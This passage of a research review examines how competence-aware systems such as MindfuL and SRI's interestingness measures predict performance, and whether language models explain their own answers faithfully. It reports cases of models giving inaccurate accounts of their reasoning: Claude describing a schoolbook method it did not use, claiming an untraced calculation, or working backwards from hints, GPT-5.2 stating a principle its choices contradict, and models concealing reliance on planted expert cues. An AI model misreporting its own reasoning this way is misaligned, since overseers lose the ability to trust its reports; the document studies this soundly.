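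On the park images, PaRCE's AUROC was 0.98 for unfamiliar images but only 0.58 for errors on familiar ones. Output probability had the opposite pattern on the lunar images, with 0.76 for unfamiliar images and 0.91 for errors. PaRCE's formula also treats every unfamiliar image as a failure, because it is based on an inequality that leaves out cases where the classifier succeeds anyway. This is right for a 20 km/h sign when the classifier has no such label, but too pessimistic for a familiar sign in unfamiliar light.

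One alternative is to predict accuracy under the new conditions directly. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten algorithms that do this for a whole set of unfamiliar data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The algorithms work for some shifts, such as artificial corruptions of images, but not for all complex real-world shifts. An algorithm that predicts accuracy well on photographs with added noise may predict it poorly on photographs taken in another country.

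## Deriving a network's strategies from its internal activity

A novelty detector can flag an unfamiliar scene, but it does not describe how the system carries out its task. BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built MindfuL, their CAML system, to add that description. MindfuL identifies the current conditions, predicts which strategy a neural network will use under them, and estimates whether the network will succeed. Julia Filiberti Allen led the project and wrote her doctoral dissertation about it, *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (Allen, 2021). She first tried the idea on a simple game and then built the complete system around an obstacle detector.

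### Strategies in a pursuit game

In the game, a pursuer chases a target across a plane and wins by getting within 50 metres of it. The pursuer loses if the target gets more than 1,200 metres away or if 500 seconds pass. The target does not try to escape, but it can move at up to 8 metres per second, while the pursuer can reach only 2. The pursuer also has only noisy measurements of the target's position.

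A neural network steers the pursuer. Every second it receives 18 numbers that describe the target's estimated position and velocity, the uncertainty of those estimates, and the pursuer's own position and velocity. It outputs a change of heading and an acceleration. Allen trained the network over 30,000 games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 5,000 further games, the pursuer caught more than twice as many targets as one that always steered straight at the target.

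Allen first looked for strategies by eye. In one common pattern, which she called "L-shaped", the pursuer approaches at a right angle to the target's path and then turns about 90 degrees towards the target. She then tried to find such patterns automatically from the network's internal activity.

The network has two hidden layers between its input and its output, with 400 and 300 units. For each of a game's 500 seconds, Allen recorded the output of every hidden unit and the two steering commands, a total of 702 values. She calls the resulting 351,000 numbers per game the network's behaviour. She then used a method called UMAP to reduce each game to a single point on a plane. UMAP links each game to its nearest neighbours (here 100), with stronger links to closer ones, and arranges the points so that their links match the original links as closely as possible. Finally, Allen grouped the points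 by *k*-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, *k*. Allen found that the benefit of adding clusters diminished between 9 and 14, and chose 13 because it best separated wins from losses. She then watched games from each cluster and described what they had in common. Three clusters contained only wins, including "head-on approaches" and "L-shaped maneuvers".

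Allen takes this as evidence that knowing the strategy helps to predict performance. However, she chose the number of clusters partly for how well they separated wins from losses, which weakens this evidence. One cluster's name, "Large distance traveled, no capture", even includes the result. The method also uses activity from the whole game, so it can only place a game in a cluster once the game is over.

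Allen also clustered the games by their steering commands alone, and every cluster contained a mixture of outcomes. She concludes that a network's internal activity carries more information about its performance than its actions do. But the hidden units compute their outputs from the 18 inputs, which include both players' positions. Winning depends on the distance between the players, which the steering commands do not contain. Testing whether the network's internal processing adds anything would require comparing the clusters made from hidden-unit activity with clusters made from the inputs.

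### Commitment and winning

Allen also proposed a measure of "commitment", intended to capture whether a network sticks to one strategy or wavers between several. It is based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a unit *n* over a period of time, the entropy is

$$H_n = -\sum_t p_n(t)\,\log p_n(t)$$

where *p* is the unit's output at time *t* as a share of its total output over the period. (The software function that Allen used converts outputs to shares automatically.) She added up the entropies of all 702 values from a given moment to the end of the game, and called the sum volatility. Commitment is the highest volatility in the game with a minus sign in front. Volatility falls as less of the game remains, so the highest value is the one for the whole game.

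Commitment was significantly higher in games the pursuer won than in either kind of loss, and the pursuer won every game with a value above −342. The pattern had exceptions at lower values. It also varied between clusters: one cluster of jagged paths had low commitment but contained only wins, while the chases in a straight-line cluster had high commitment but often ended with the target out of range. Allen had also considered the standard deviation as a measure of volatility, but rejected it partly because it differed little between wins and losses. She therefore chose the commitment measure partly for its link with winning.

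Entropy is also a doubtful measure of wavering. Over four seconds, a unit with constant output produces a quarter of its total in each second, which gives an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible. The steady unit therefore counts as the most volatile. A unit that alternates between on and off each second has an entropy of only 0.69. A unit that is on for two seconds and then off for two has the same entropy, because entropy ignores the order of events and so cannot distinguish a single change from constant switching.

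Volatility also depends on the length of the game. A constant output has an entropy of 4.6 over 100 seconds and 6.2 over 500. A capture ends the game early, which lowers volatility, while a game lost on time always runs the full 500 seconds. Game length may therefore account for part of the difference in volatility between those two outcomes. It is a less obvious explanation for the games that the pursuer lost on distance, since those also end early.

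### Turning images into conditions

MindfuL's main application was an obstacle detector for a simulated vehicle. The detector is a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with a new final layer that outputs "blocked" or "free". In Allen's version, a scene counts as blocked if an obstacle is within 6 metres. Planer and Sierchio describe a later version that estimates distance, in which any obstacle within 8 metres requires a manoeuvre. They generated 80,000 images in a simulator, in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

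MindfuL uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical method common in document analysis, to find conditions without a ready-made list. Given a large collection of newspaper articles, the method finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics. It then describes each article as a mixture of topics, such as 70% football and 30% finance. MindfuL treats each image as an article and its small visual features, together with their positions, as the words.

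Nobody has to fix the number of topics beforehand. The usual comparison is with a restaurant that has unlimited tables, where each new customer tends to join a crowded one. If *i* − 1 customers are already seated, *n* of them at table *k*, then

$$P(\text{join table } k)=\frac{n_k}{\alpha+i-1},\qquad P(\text{new table})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}$$

where *α* is an adjustable constant. With *α* = 1 and nine customers at tables of six and three, the tenth joins the larger table with a probability of 60%, joins the smaller with 30%, and starts a new one with 10%. Features group into topics in a similar way, and new topics appear only when the data calls for them. The word "hierarchical" means that all images draw on the same set of topics, like branches of a restaurant chain with one menu. After training, MindfuL fixes this set so that it can describe new images in the same terms.

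The topics come without names. Allen's team spent about four and a half hours labelling images with terms such as "dark" and "building close", and the software carried these labels over to the topics. It also used labels from AlexNet to attach the word "volcano" to a topic that was prominent in scenes with lava. Other topics remained obscure. High values of Topic 16 made MindfuL more likely to predict one strategy, but Allen could not find anything the images with high values had in common.

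MindfuL compares the present scene with past ones by their topic mixtures, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *P* is the present mixture and *Q* a past one. The result is zero if the two are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the present scene is 70% "dark" and 30% "building close". Its divergence from a past scene with a 60:40 mixture is 0.02, and from one with a 10:90 mixture it is 1.03. MindfuL counts the stored images similar to the present one, so this part of the system also detects novelty. When the team simulated a camera falling out of its housing, the count dropped from about 10,000 to about 200.

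### Predicting strategy and performance

To define the detector's strategies, Allen applied UMAP and *k*-means to the 4,096 outputs of its second-to-last layer. She chose 11 clusters and could describe what the images in nine of them had in common. A second neural network then learned to predict the cluster from an image's topic mixture. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. Merging clusters that the predictor often confused would have raised this to about 85% but left only four strategies, which Allen considered too broad to be very informative to a user.

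Another model predicts whether the detector's answer is correct. Its inputs are the topic mixture and the detector's output, so its estimate is a form of after-the-fact confidence. The model was right 98.8% of the time on the training images and 68% of the time on test images, which included new obstacles.

Always predicting "correct" is a more demanding baseline for the 68% than the 50% chance of guessing correctly that Allen uses. The detector was right on 96% of the training images and 69% of the test images, so this baseline would have had the same scores, and the model did no better than it on the test images. The model's probabilities might still have ranked the images usefully, but accuracy doesn't measure that.

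Next to the camera image, the operator's screen shows the number of similar past images, the detector's performance on them, its predicted current performance, and the predicted strategy. In one example, MindfuL had found 8,312 similar images and labeled the situation "suitable" and "familiar". In another, with rain falling and a building close on the left, predicted performance fell to 51%. The software also writes a competency statement and recommends either continuing or taking over manually.

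The screen also lists the topics that most influenced each prediction. MindfuL finds them with SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. A topic's share is the average change in the prediction from adding that topic to different combinations of the others. These shares explain the output of MindfuL's own predictors, so they do not show which parts of the image led the obstacle detector to output "blocked".

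With 10,000 stored images, the system took 1.83 seconds to update. Allen says this is faster than users need, which is reasonable for an analyst checking photographs. But a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 18 metres in that time, more than twice the later version's 8-metre threshold.

### The 2022 scores

Planer and Sierchio reported much better results from the later version, using the measures they had defined for CAML.

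| Measure | What it assesses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether MindfuL identifies the conditions that control competence | Above 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution over strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether its performance estimate falls within the expected band | 80% with a few combinations of conditions, 99% with the full set |

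The result may have improved partly because the team now used strategy and performance data when learning the topics. Planer and Sierchio say this produced much more useful conditions. The detector had also changed, so the 90% is not directly comparable with Allen's 64%.

These are the developer's own figures, from a two-page paper, and all the scenes were simulated. Coverage is easier to measure in a simulator, because the developers know whether they switched on rain or darkness. On a real road, nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter. Planer and Sierchio also measured the detector's competence on its training data and give no separate scores for unfamiliar scenes. Such scores would be useful, given the fall from 98.8% to 68% in Allen's earlier test.

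The two highest scores are also hard to interpret. The paper does not explain when a distribution over strategies counts as correct. If any nonzero probability on the actual strategy were enough, a forecast that included every strategy would always score 100%. Fidelity uses the Brier score, but the paper does not say how it converts that score to a percentage. If fidelity were 1 minus the Brier score, a constant forecast of 96% for a detector that is right 96% of the time would score about 96%. The paper gives an example of a requirement for reliability, which concerns whether the car avoids the obstacles, but reports no result for it.

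### SRI's measures of "interestingness"

SRI International, another CAML contractor, started from quantities that already have a meaning. An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation, and a probability for each possible action. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use these to calculate several measures at every step. One of them, confidence, is

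$$C = 1-2J,\qquad J=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\log p_i$$

where *p* is the probability of each of the *n* actions. If four actions are equally likely, confidence is −1. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.76. Another measure, incongruity, compares the agent's previous estimate of future reward with the reward it then receives plus its new estimate, so a large difference marks a surprise.

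Their agent commanded an army in the video game StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy command centre. In 1,000 games it succeeded 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time, and ran out of time in the rest. Sequeira and colleagues grouped the games into seven clusters by how the measures changed over time. In one cluster, the agent captured a building that gave it aircraft and used them to destroy the command centre. Its average confidence was 0.36. In three others, it gained tanks and then wandered around, with an average confidence between −0.25 and −0.37. A developer can use this result to decide, for example, to give the agent more training with tanks.

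They also used SHAP to examine individual moments. The agent was usually confident when commanding aircraft, but in one game its confidence suddenly dropped. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground units fought enemy soldiers. Sequeira and colleagues suggest keeping ground units out of such fights when aircraft are available.

However, confidence in this sense does not estimate success, so an operator who treated low confidence as a warning might interrupt a competent agent. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, applied the method to two more tasks, including making a simulated one-legged robot hop forwards. The hopping agent performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8, partly because moving the foot has little effect in mid-air, so the choice of action hardly matters there.

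The number of clusters was again partly a matter of choice. For Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, 14 clusters scored best on a standard measure of clustering quality, but Sequeira and Gervasio presented five because this better balanced the number of clusters against their size. Two of the five, containing 133 of the 1,000 recordings, show no variation in score or length. They probably consist of the same sequence of play repeated many times, which almost any clustering method would group together. Neither SRI study tested whether the results helped people understand the agents.

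### Explanation or label

MindfuL clusters the 4,096 values that determine the obstacle detector's output, since the final layer computes "blocked" or "free" from them alone. But a cluster only summarizes those values and may leave out the part that decided the answer. If a cluster of night images contains both blocked and free scenes, being in that cluster does not explain why the detector called one of them blocked.

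Many of the names also describe the scene instead of the method. Allen's example of a strategy is a hypothetical aircraft detector that "looked for wings". The clusters she found for the obstacle detector have descriptions such as night and red objects, which are conditions. Dark images would probably produce similar activity in almost any image classifier, whatever it does with them. Allen's team also tried adjusting the clusters to align with labelled properties of the environment, such as lava. This makes the clusters easier to name but makes strategies harder to distinguish from conditions.

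The names from the pursuit game do describe ways of acting, but Allen had already seen the L-shaped path without looking inside the network. She suggests that the pursuer must have a plan before it makes its 90-degree turn. But the network has no memory, and its output each second depends only on the 18 inputs it receives at that moment. It cannot store a decision to turn later, so the L shape must come from a long series of separate responses to a changing situation.

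Testing whether a cluster drives behaviour would require changing the network's activity, and neither Allen nor Planer and Sierchio report such an experiment. One could replace the activity that an image produces with activity typical of another cluster and see whether the detector's answers and errors change as expected for that cluster. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. In the pursuit game, the experimenter would have to repeat the replacement every second, because the network would otherwise return to its usual response at the next step.

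A simulator also lets researchers change one feature of a scene at a time. Allen named one cluster "shadow detection". If the detector relies on shadows in those images, removing the shadow but leaving the obstacle should change its answer more often there than in other clusters. An even simpler test is to check whether the cluster helps predict errors beyond what the lighting, the weather and the detector's output already predict, since otherwise the operator gains nothing from seeing it.

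The clusters must also be stable enough to test. Allen reports that UMAP fits new data poorly into an existing map, and that some new images ended up in clusters that looked wrong to people. She treated these assignments as the true strategies when scoring MindfuL's predictions, so a prediction could count as correct by matching a bad assignment.

Even a label can be useful, though. Planer and Sierchio give the example of a detector that normally uses strategy 1 in darkness. If it is dark and the detector's activity matches strategy 8, which has only occurred in sunshine, something has probably gone wrong. An alarm based on this mismatch would work without anyone understanding either strategy if mismatches tend to accompany errors, but Planer and Sierchio do not report how often that happens.

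## Whether language models can explain how they reached an answer

MindfuL's developers had to cluster an obstacle detector's internal activity and name the clusters themselves to find out what strategies it used. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Users can ask it how it reached an answer, and it will usually give a clear, fluent account, but it is difficult to find out whether that account is true.

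### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did one simple sum with the computation behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. A one-word answer leaves no room for written working, so the model had to do the sum internally.

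The study describes this computation in terms of features, meaning patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept people can recognise. Two paths run in parallel. In the first, which estimates the rough size of the answer, a feature for adding something near 57 activates another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which supports answers near 92. In the second, which finds the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates one that works like the entry for 6 plus 9 in an addition table, which supports answers ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

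Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the traced circuits work differently. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic directly, in whatever way training happened to produce.

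The model phrased its reply as a report of what it had done, and that report was apparently false. But "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95.

That verdict depends on the accuracy of the tracing method. Each of Claude's artificial neurons takes part in many unrelated functions, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable replacement model, with 30 million features, to approximate their activity. They left out the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and copied Claude's own attention patterns for each prompt. They also added correction terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret these terms. They then drew a graph of which features influence which, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. The graph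 is a hypothesis about Claude, because the replacement model could reach the same output through different steps.

To test such hypotheses, the researchers changed the activity inside Claude itself. The last-digit feature for 6 plus 9 was active in some unexpected contexts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so predicting the year of volume 36 means adding 36 to 1959, whose last digits are 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected for a sum ending in 8.

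This is good evidence that the last-digit feature does what the graph suggests, but it does not show that the graph is complete. The parts that nobody can read could contain some further process. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, which is too slow for checking a model's explanations in everyday use.

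### Plausibility, prediction and mechanism

When people call an explanation good, they may mean that it is plausible, that it predicts what the model will do, or that it describes the mechanism that produced the answer. The model's account of its addition meets the first two standards but not the third. It is plausible because most people would describe their own addition the same way. It also predicts fairly well, since someone who believed it would expect the model to answer 94 to 36 + 58 and would probably be right.

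A false description can still lead to wrong predictions about mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 for 36 + 59, and makes this mistake only in sums that need a carry. If Claude's rough estimate came out at 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would also be 85. But the estimate could be wrong in the same way in a sum without a carry, where the schoolbook description gives no reason to expect an error. An engineer would need the true description to know where the model's ability ends.

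In this report, a faithful explanation is one that reflects what determined the output. Researchers can rarely observe that directly, so many instead test whether an explanation helps predict the model's behavior.

### Explanations as aids to prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define a faithful explanation as one that helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model, the observer, sees the description and the answer, along with a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects, such as age or cholesterol. The observer guesses the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

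The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the explanation has removed 0.06 of a possible 0.20, so the gain is 0.30. A score of 1 means that the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation. A negative score means that it would have done better without it.

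Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets are tables of records on subjects such as diabetes, income and employee turnover, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. For the tables, both questions in each pair come from the dataset, which avoids the odd cases that automatic editing can create, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The results are averages over five language models that served as observers.

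Explanations improved the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for one of the Gemma 3 models. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 34.7% of the possible improvement. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. Gains varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of some smaller models made the observers less accurate, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

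No model could have scored 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question many times and estimated that the highest possible score was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The gains also depend on the observer. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker observers by 11 to 12 percentage points, but that of the two stronger ones by only about 5. One reason is that all five were biased toward predicting a change in the model's answer. When the answer had in fact stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. An explanation could have this effect merely by making the first answer sound well founded, even if the stated reasons were not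 the real ones.

### A model's own explanation and a stranger's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible justification would work as well as a model's own explanation. They replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible justification would work, the swap should make no difference. They used the top three models in each family.

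| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that they have information about their own workings that an outsider lacks.

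But explanations written by a different model produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. That model had no information about the first model's workings and had only written a reasonable case for the same answer. Most of the benefit in this experiment is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge.

Even the remaining difference has another possible source. Suppose a model gives unusual weight to age when it judges heart disease. Asked to explain an answer, it might work through the case again without access to the original computation, give age the same unusual weight, and name it as the reason. This reconstruction would still predict the model's behaviour better than an outsider's explanation, because the same tendency shaped both the answer and the explanation.

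### A misleading explanation from GPT-5.2

In one driving dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". This explanation implies that it would continue straight whenever the numbers are equal, but when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

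The stated principle of inaction fits only the first choice, while a rule of sparing the women would fit both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. However, the models answered each version only once, and a model that tossed a coin each time would produce this pair of choices a quarter of the time. Establishing a preference for sparing women would require repeating both versions many times. The explanation fails either way, because a model that tosses a coin isn't following the stated principle either.

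Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age, so the dilemma about men and women is not typical of these failures. Although the average gain is positive, someone who reads a single explanation may be unable to tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

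### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these steps are already in the text when the model produces its answer, so they can influence the answer, but may not.

Anthropic describes cases where Claude's written reasoning matched what researchers observed inside the model, and cases where it didn't. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, the researchers found an internal feature for the intermediate step its written reasoning implied, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate values that would lead to the hinted result.

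Finding no calculation is weaker evidence than the hinted case, because the tracing method misses much of what the model does. In the hinted case, the researchers saw an influence that the written steps did not show. A reader who checked only whether each step looked reasonable could miss it.

Mayne and colleagues also used their prediction test to compare written reasoning with explanations meant for the user. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations helped observers more. But the reasoning was over five times as long, with an average of 722 words against 135, and the models were asked for the factors that mattered only when they wrote the explanations. A complete record of the steps could accurately describe how a model reached its answer and still be harder to use than a short summary, so this result is weak evidence of which of the two is more accurate.

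### Training models to explain themselves

If models learn to explain and to calculate separately, training might connect the two. Explanations seem to improve somewhat even without training aimed at this. Mayne and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training and found that explanations became more predictive during the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

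In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion adjustable parameters, to describe features that earlier researchers had found in the original model. The earlier researchers had already described these features. For example, a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris might have the description "city names". During training, Li and colleagues inserted a feature's activity pattern directly into the copy, which learned to produce the existing description. They then tested the copy on 1,550 features it had not seen, and another language model graded how close its descriptions were to the existing ones.

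The trained copy scored 76 out of 100, while the untrained model scored 40 even when the researchers counted only its best of five attempts. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the trained copy had learned something beyond its examples.

Li and colleagues also trained other models to describe the same features. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 after they had aligned its internal activity with that of Llama-3.1-8B. They see this as evidence of privileged access, and report a similar advantage in predicting the effects of changing the model's internal activity and of deleting part of its input. But on the feature descriptions, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the model itself, scoring 77. The advantage seems to come from having similar internals, which close relatives also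 have.

This experiment concerns only part of the mechanism, because the researchers chose each pattern and gave it to the model. To explain its own answer, a model would have to identify which of its many patterns produced that answer.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem with this kind of training, which can change the behaviour that the model is learning to explain. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question that includes the hint "A", and B without the hint. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer from A to B. But training on many such explanations may shift the model's behaviour so that it answers B either way, which would make the explanation in its training data out of date.

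One would expect the model to repeat what its training data taught it. Guo and colleagues found that it usually described its new behaviour instead, if they also penalised it for drifting away from its old behaviour. Their training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model *M* for giving the explanation *e* when asked the question *q* about its behaviour. The second term penalises *M* when its answers *y* to ordinary inputs *x* differ from those of the original model *M*₀, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The constant *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

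The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, so the old and new behaviour still called for different explanations in some cases. In these cases, the explanations of a trained Qwen3-8B matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% on requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better.

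Guo and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers and explanations depend on the same internal activity. They copied activity from one run to another, one layer and text position at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the answer and the explanation draw on some of the same activity. In the model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53. Some positions may matter for any output, so only the increase from 0.53 to 0.89 supports a specific link between answer and explanation.

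### Training on varied behaviour

The experiments with hints are narrow because the researchers choose a possible cause in advance and the model only has to report whether it mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered that a function in a short program, given the numbers 10 and 2, would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program named the two numbers "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed them "a" and "b".

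Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of conversation they had not trained on and on questions with hints. But they only matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had just read the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested directly whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about Qwen's behaviour, and did the same with data about Llama's. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can after the same training, but neither model did.

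Training the models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. On questions with hints, the larger model correctly judged whether to credit the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training can therefore make explanations more detailed without making them more accurate.

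These findings can be reconciled with those of Guo and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Guo and colleagues asked whether a model's explanations fit its present or its former behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues asked whether a model has an advantage over an outsider, across much more varied behaviour. A model's explanations could be internally linked to its behaviour for a type of cue it has practised on, even if the model has no general ability to report the causes of its answers.

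### Reuse or reconstruction

When a model explains an answer, it may reuse the computation that produced the answer or construct a reason from the question and answer alone. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied this by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. Yet when the models explained their choices, three of the four tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

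A reader who used these explanations to predict the model's behavior would expect it to give the same answer without the sentence about the expert, and would usually be wrong. Mayne and colleagues may have measured gains because their cases involved a different kind of cause. A doctor might give a patient's age as a reason for a diagnosis, so a model that imitates human explanations will often mention it. People who solve a logic puzzle seldom say that they chose an option because someone told them to, so such a model would be less likely to mention the expert.

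The cue could still influence an explanation that never mentions it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for its influence in the models' internal activity. In the most promising case, he found a pattern that represented the cue very accurately, and altering it shifted the model's next-word probabilities in the explanation more than altering a random pattern did. But when he scrambled the labels recording which option each cue had named and repeated the procedure, altering the resulting meaningless pattern had an effect 61% to 76% as large.

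None of his tests on the three main models gave evidence of reuse that held up under such a control. The fourth model passed one test, though the changes he compared were of unequal size. He concludes that causal access is "not established", so the models may still have it in a form his tests would miss.

Attention layers let a language model draw on internal activity from earlier positions in the text, so some information about how it produced an answer may still be available when it explains that answer. It takes experiments like Eftekharizadeh's to find out whether the model uses this information. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go too far when they argue, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that models lack access to the process behind their answers because they generate explanations in the same way as any other text.

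Their criticism of the usual tests is more convincing. Changing an input and watching the output is a poor test if a missing comma can also change the output, or if the output comes from memorised material rather than the input. Mayne and colleagues reduced the first problem by using realistic cases and estimating the effect of randomness, and rewording the prompt made little difference to their results.

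Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument that a person can evaluate, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. The schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 works well as such an argument because anyone can check it. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model will handle the next case.

Models' reports about their current state have a similar weakness. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could also use a tool that was described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state, but did nothing. After using it, they lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to finishing the task. The description may have influenced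 the ratings directly, or it may have changed some internal state that the ratings accurately reflected. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

Reading a model's internal activity is not yet an easy alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave one model three tools for interpreting a second model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the second model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than when it only read the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly stated that the cause produced the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit did change the behaviour.

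Changing the suspected cause and running the model again is often more reliable than asking the model to explain its answer. A full investigation with Karvonen and colleagues' software costs one or two dollars. But this method works only for causes that someone can isolate in the prompt. It would be much harder to test whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested.

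## Predicting performance from a planner's model or a test record

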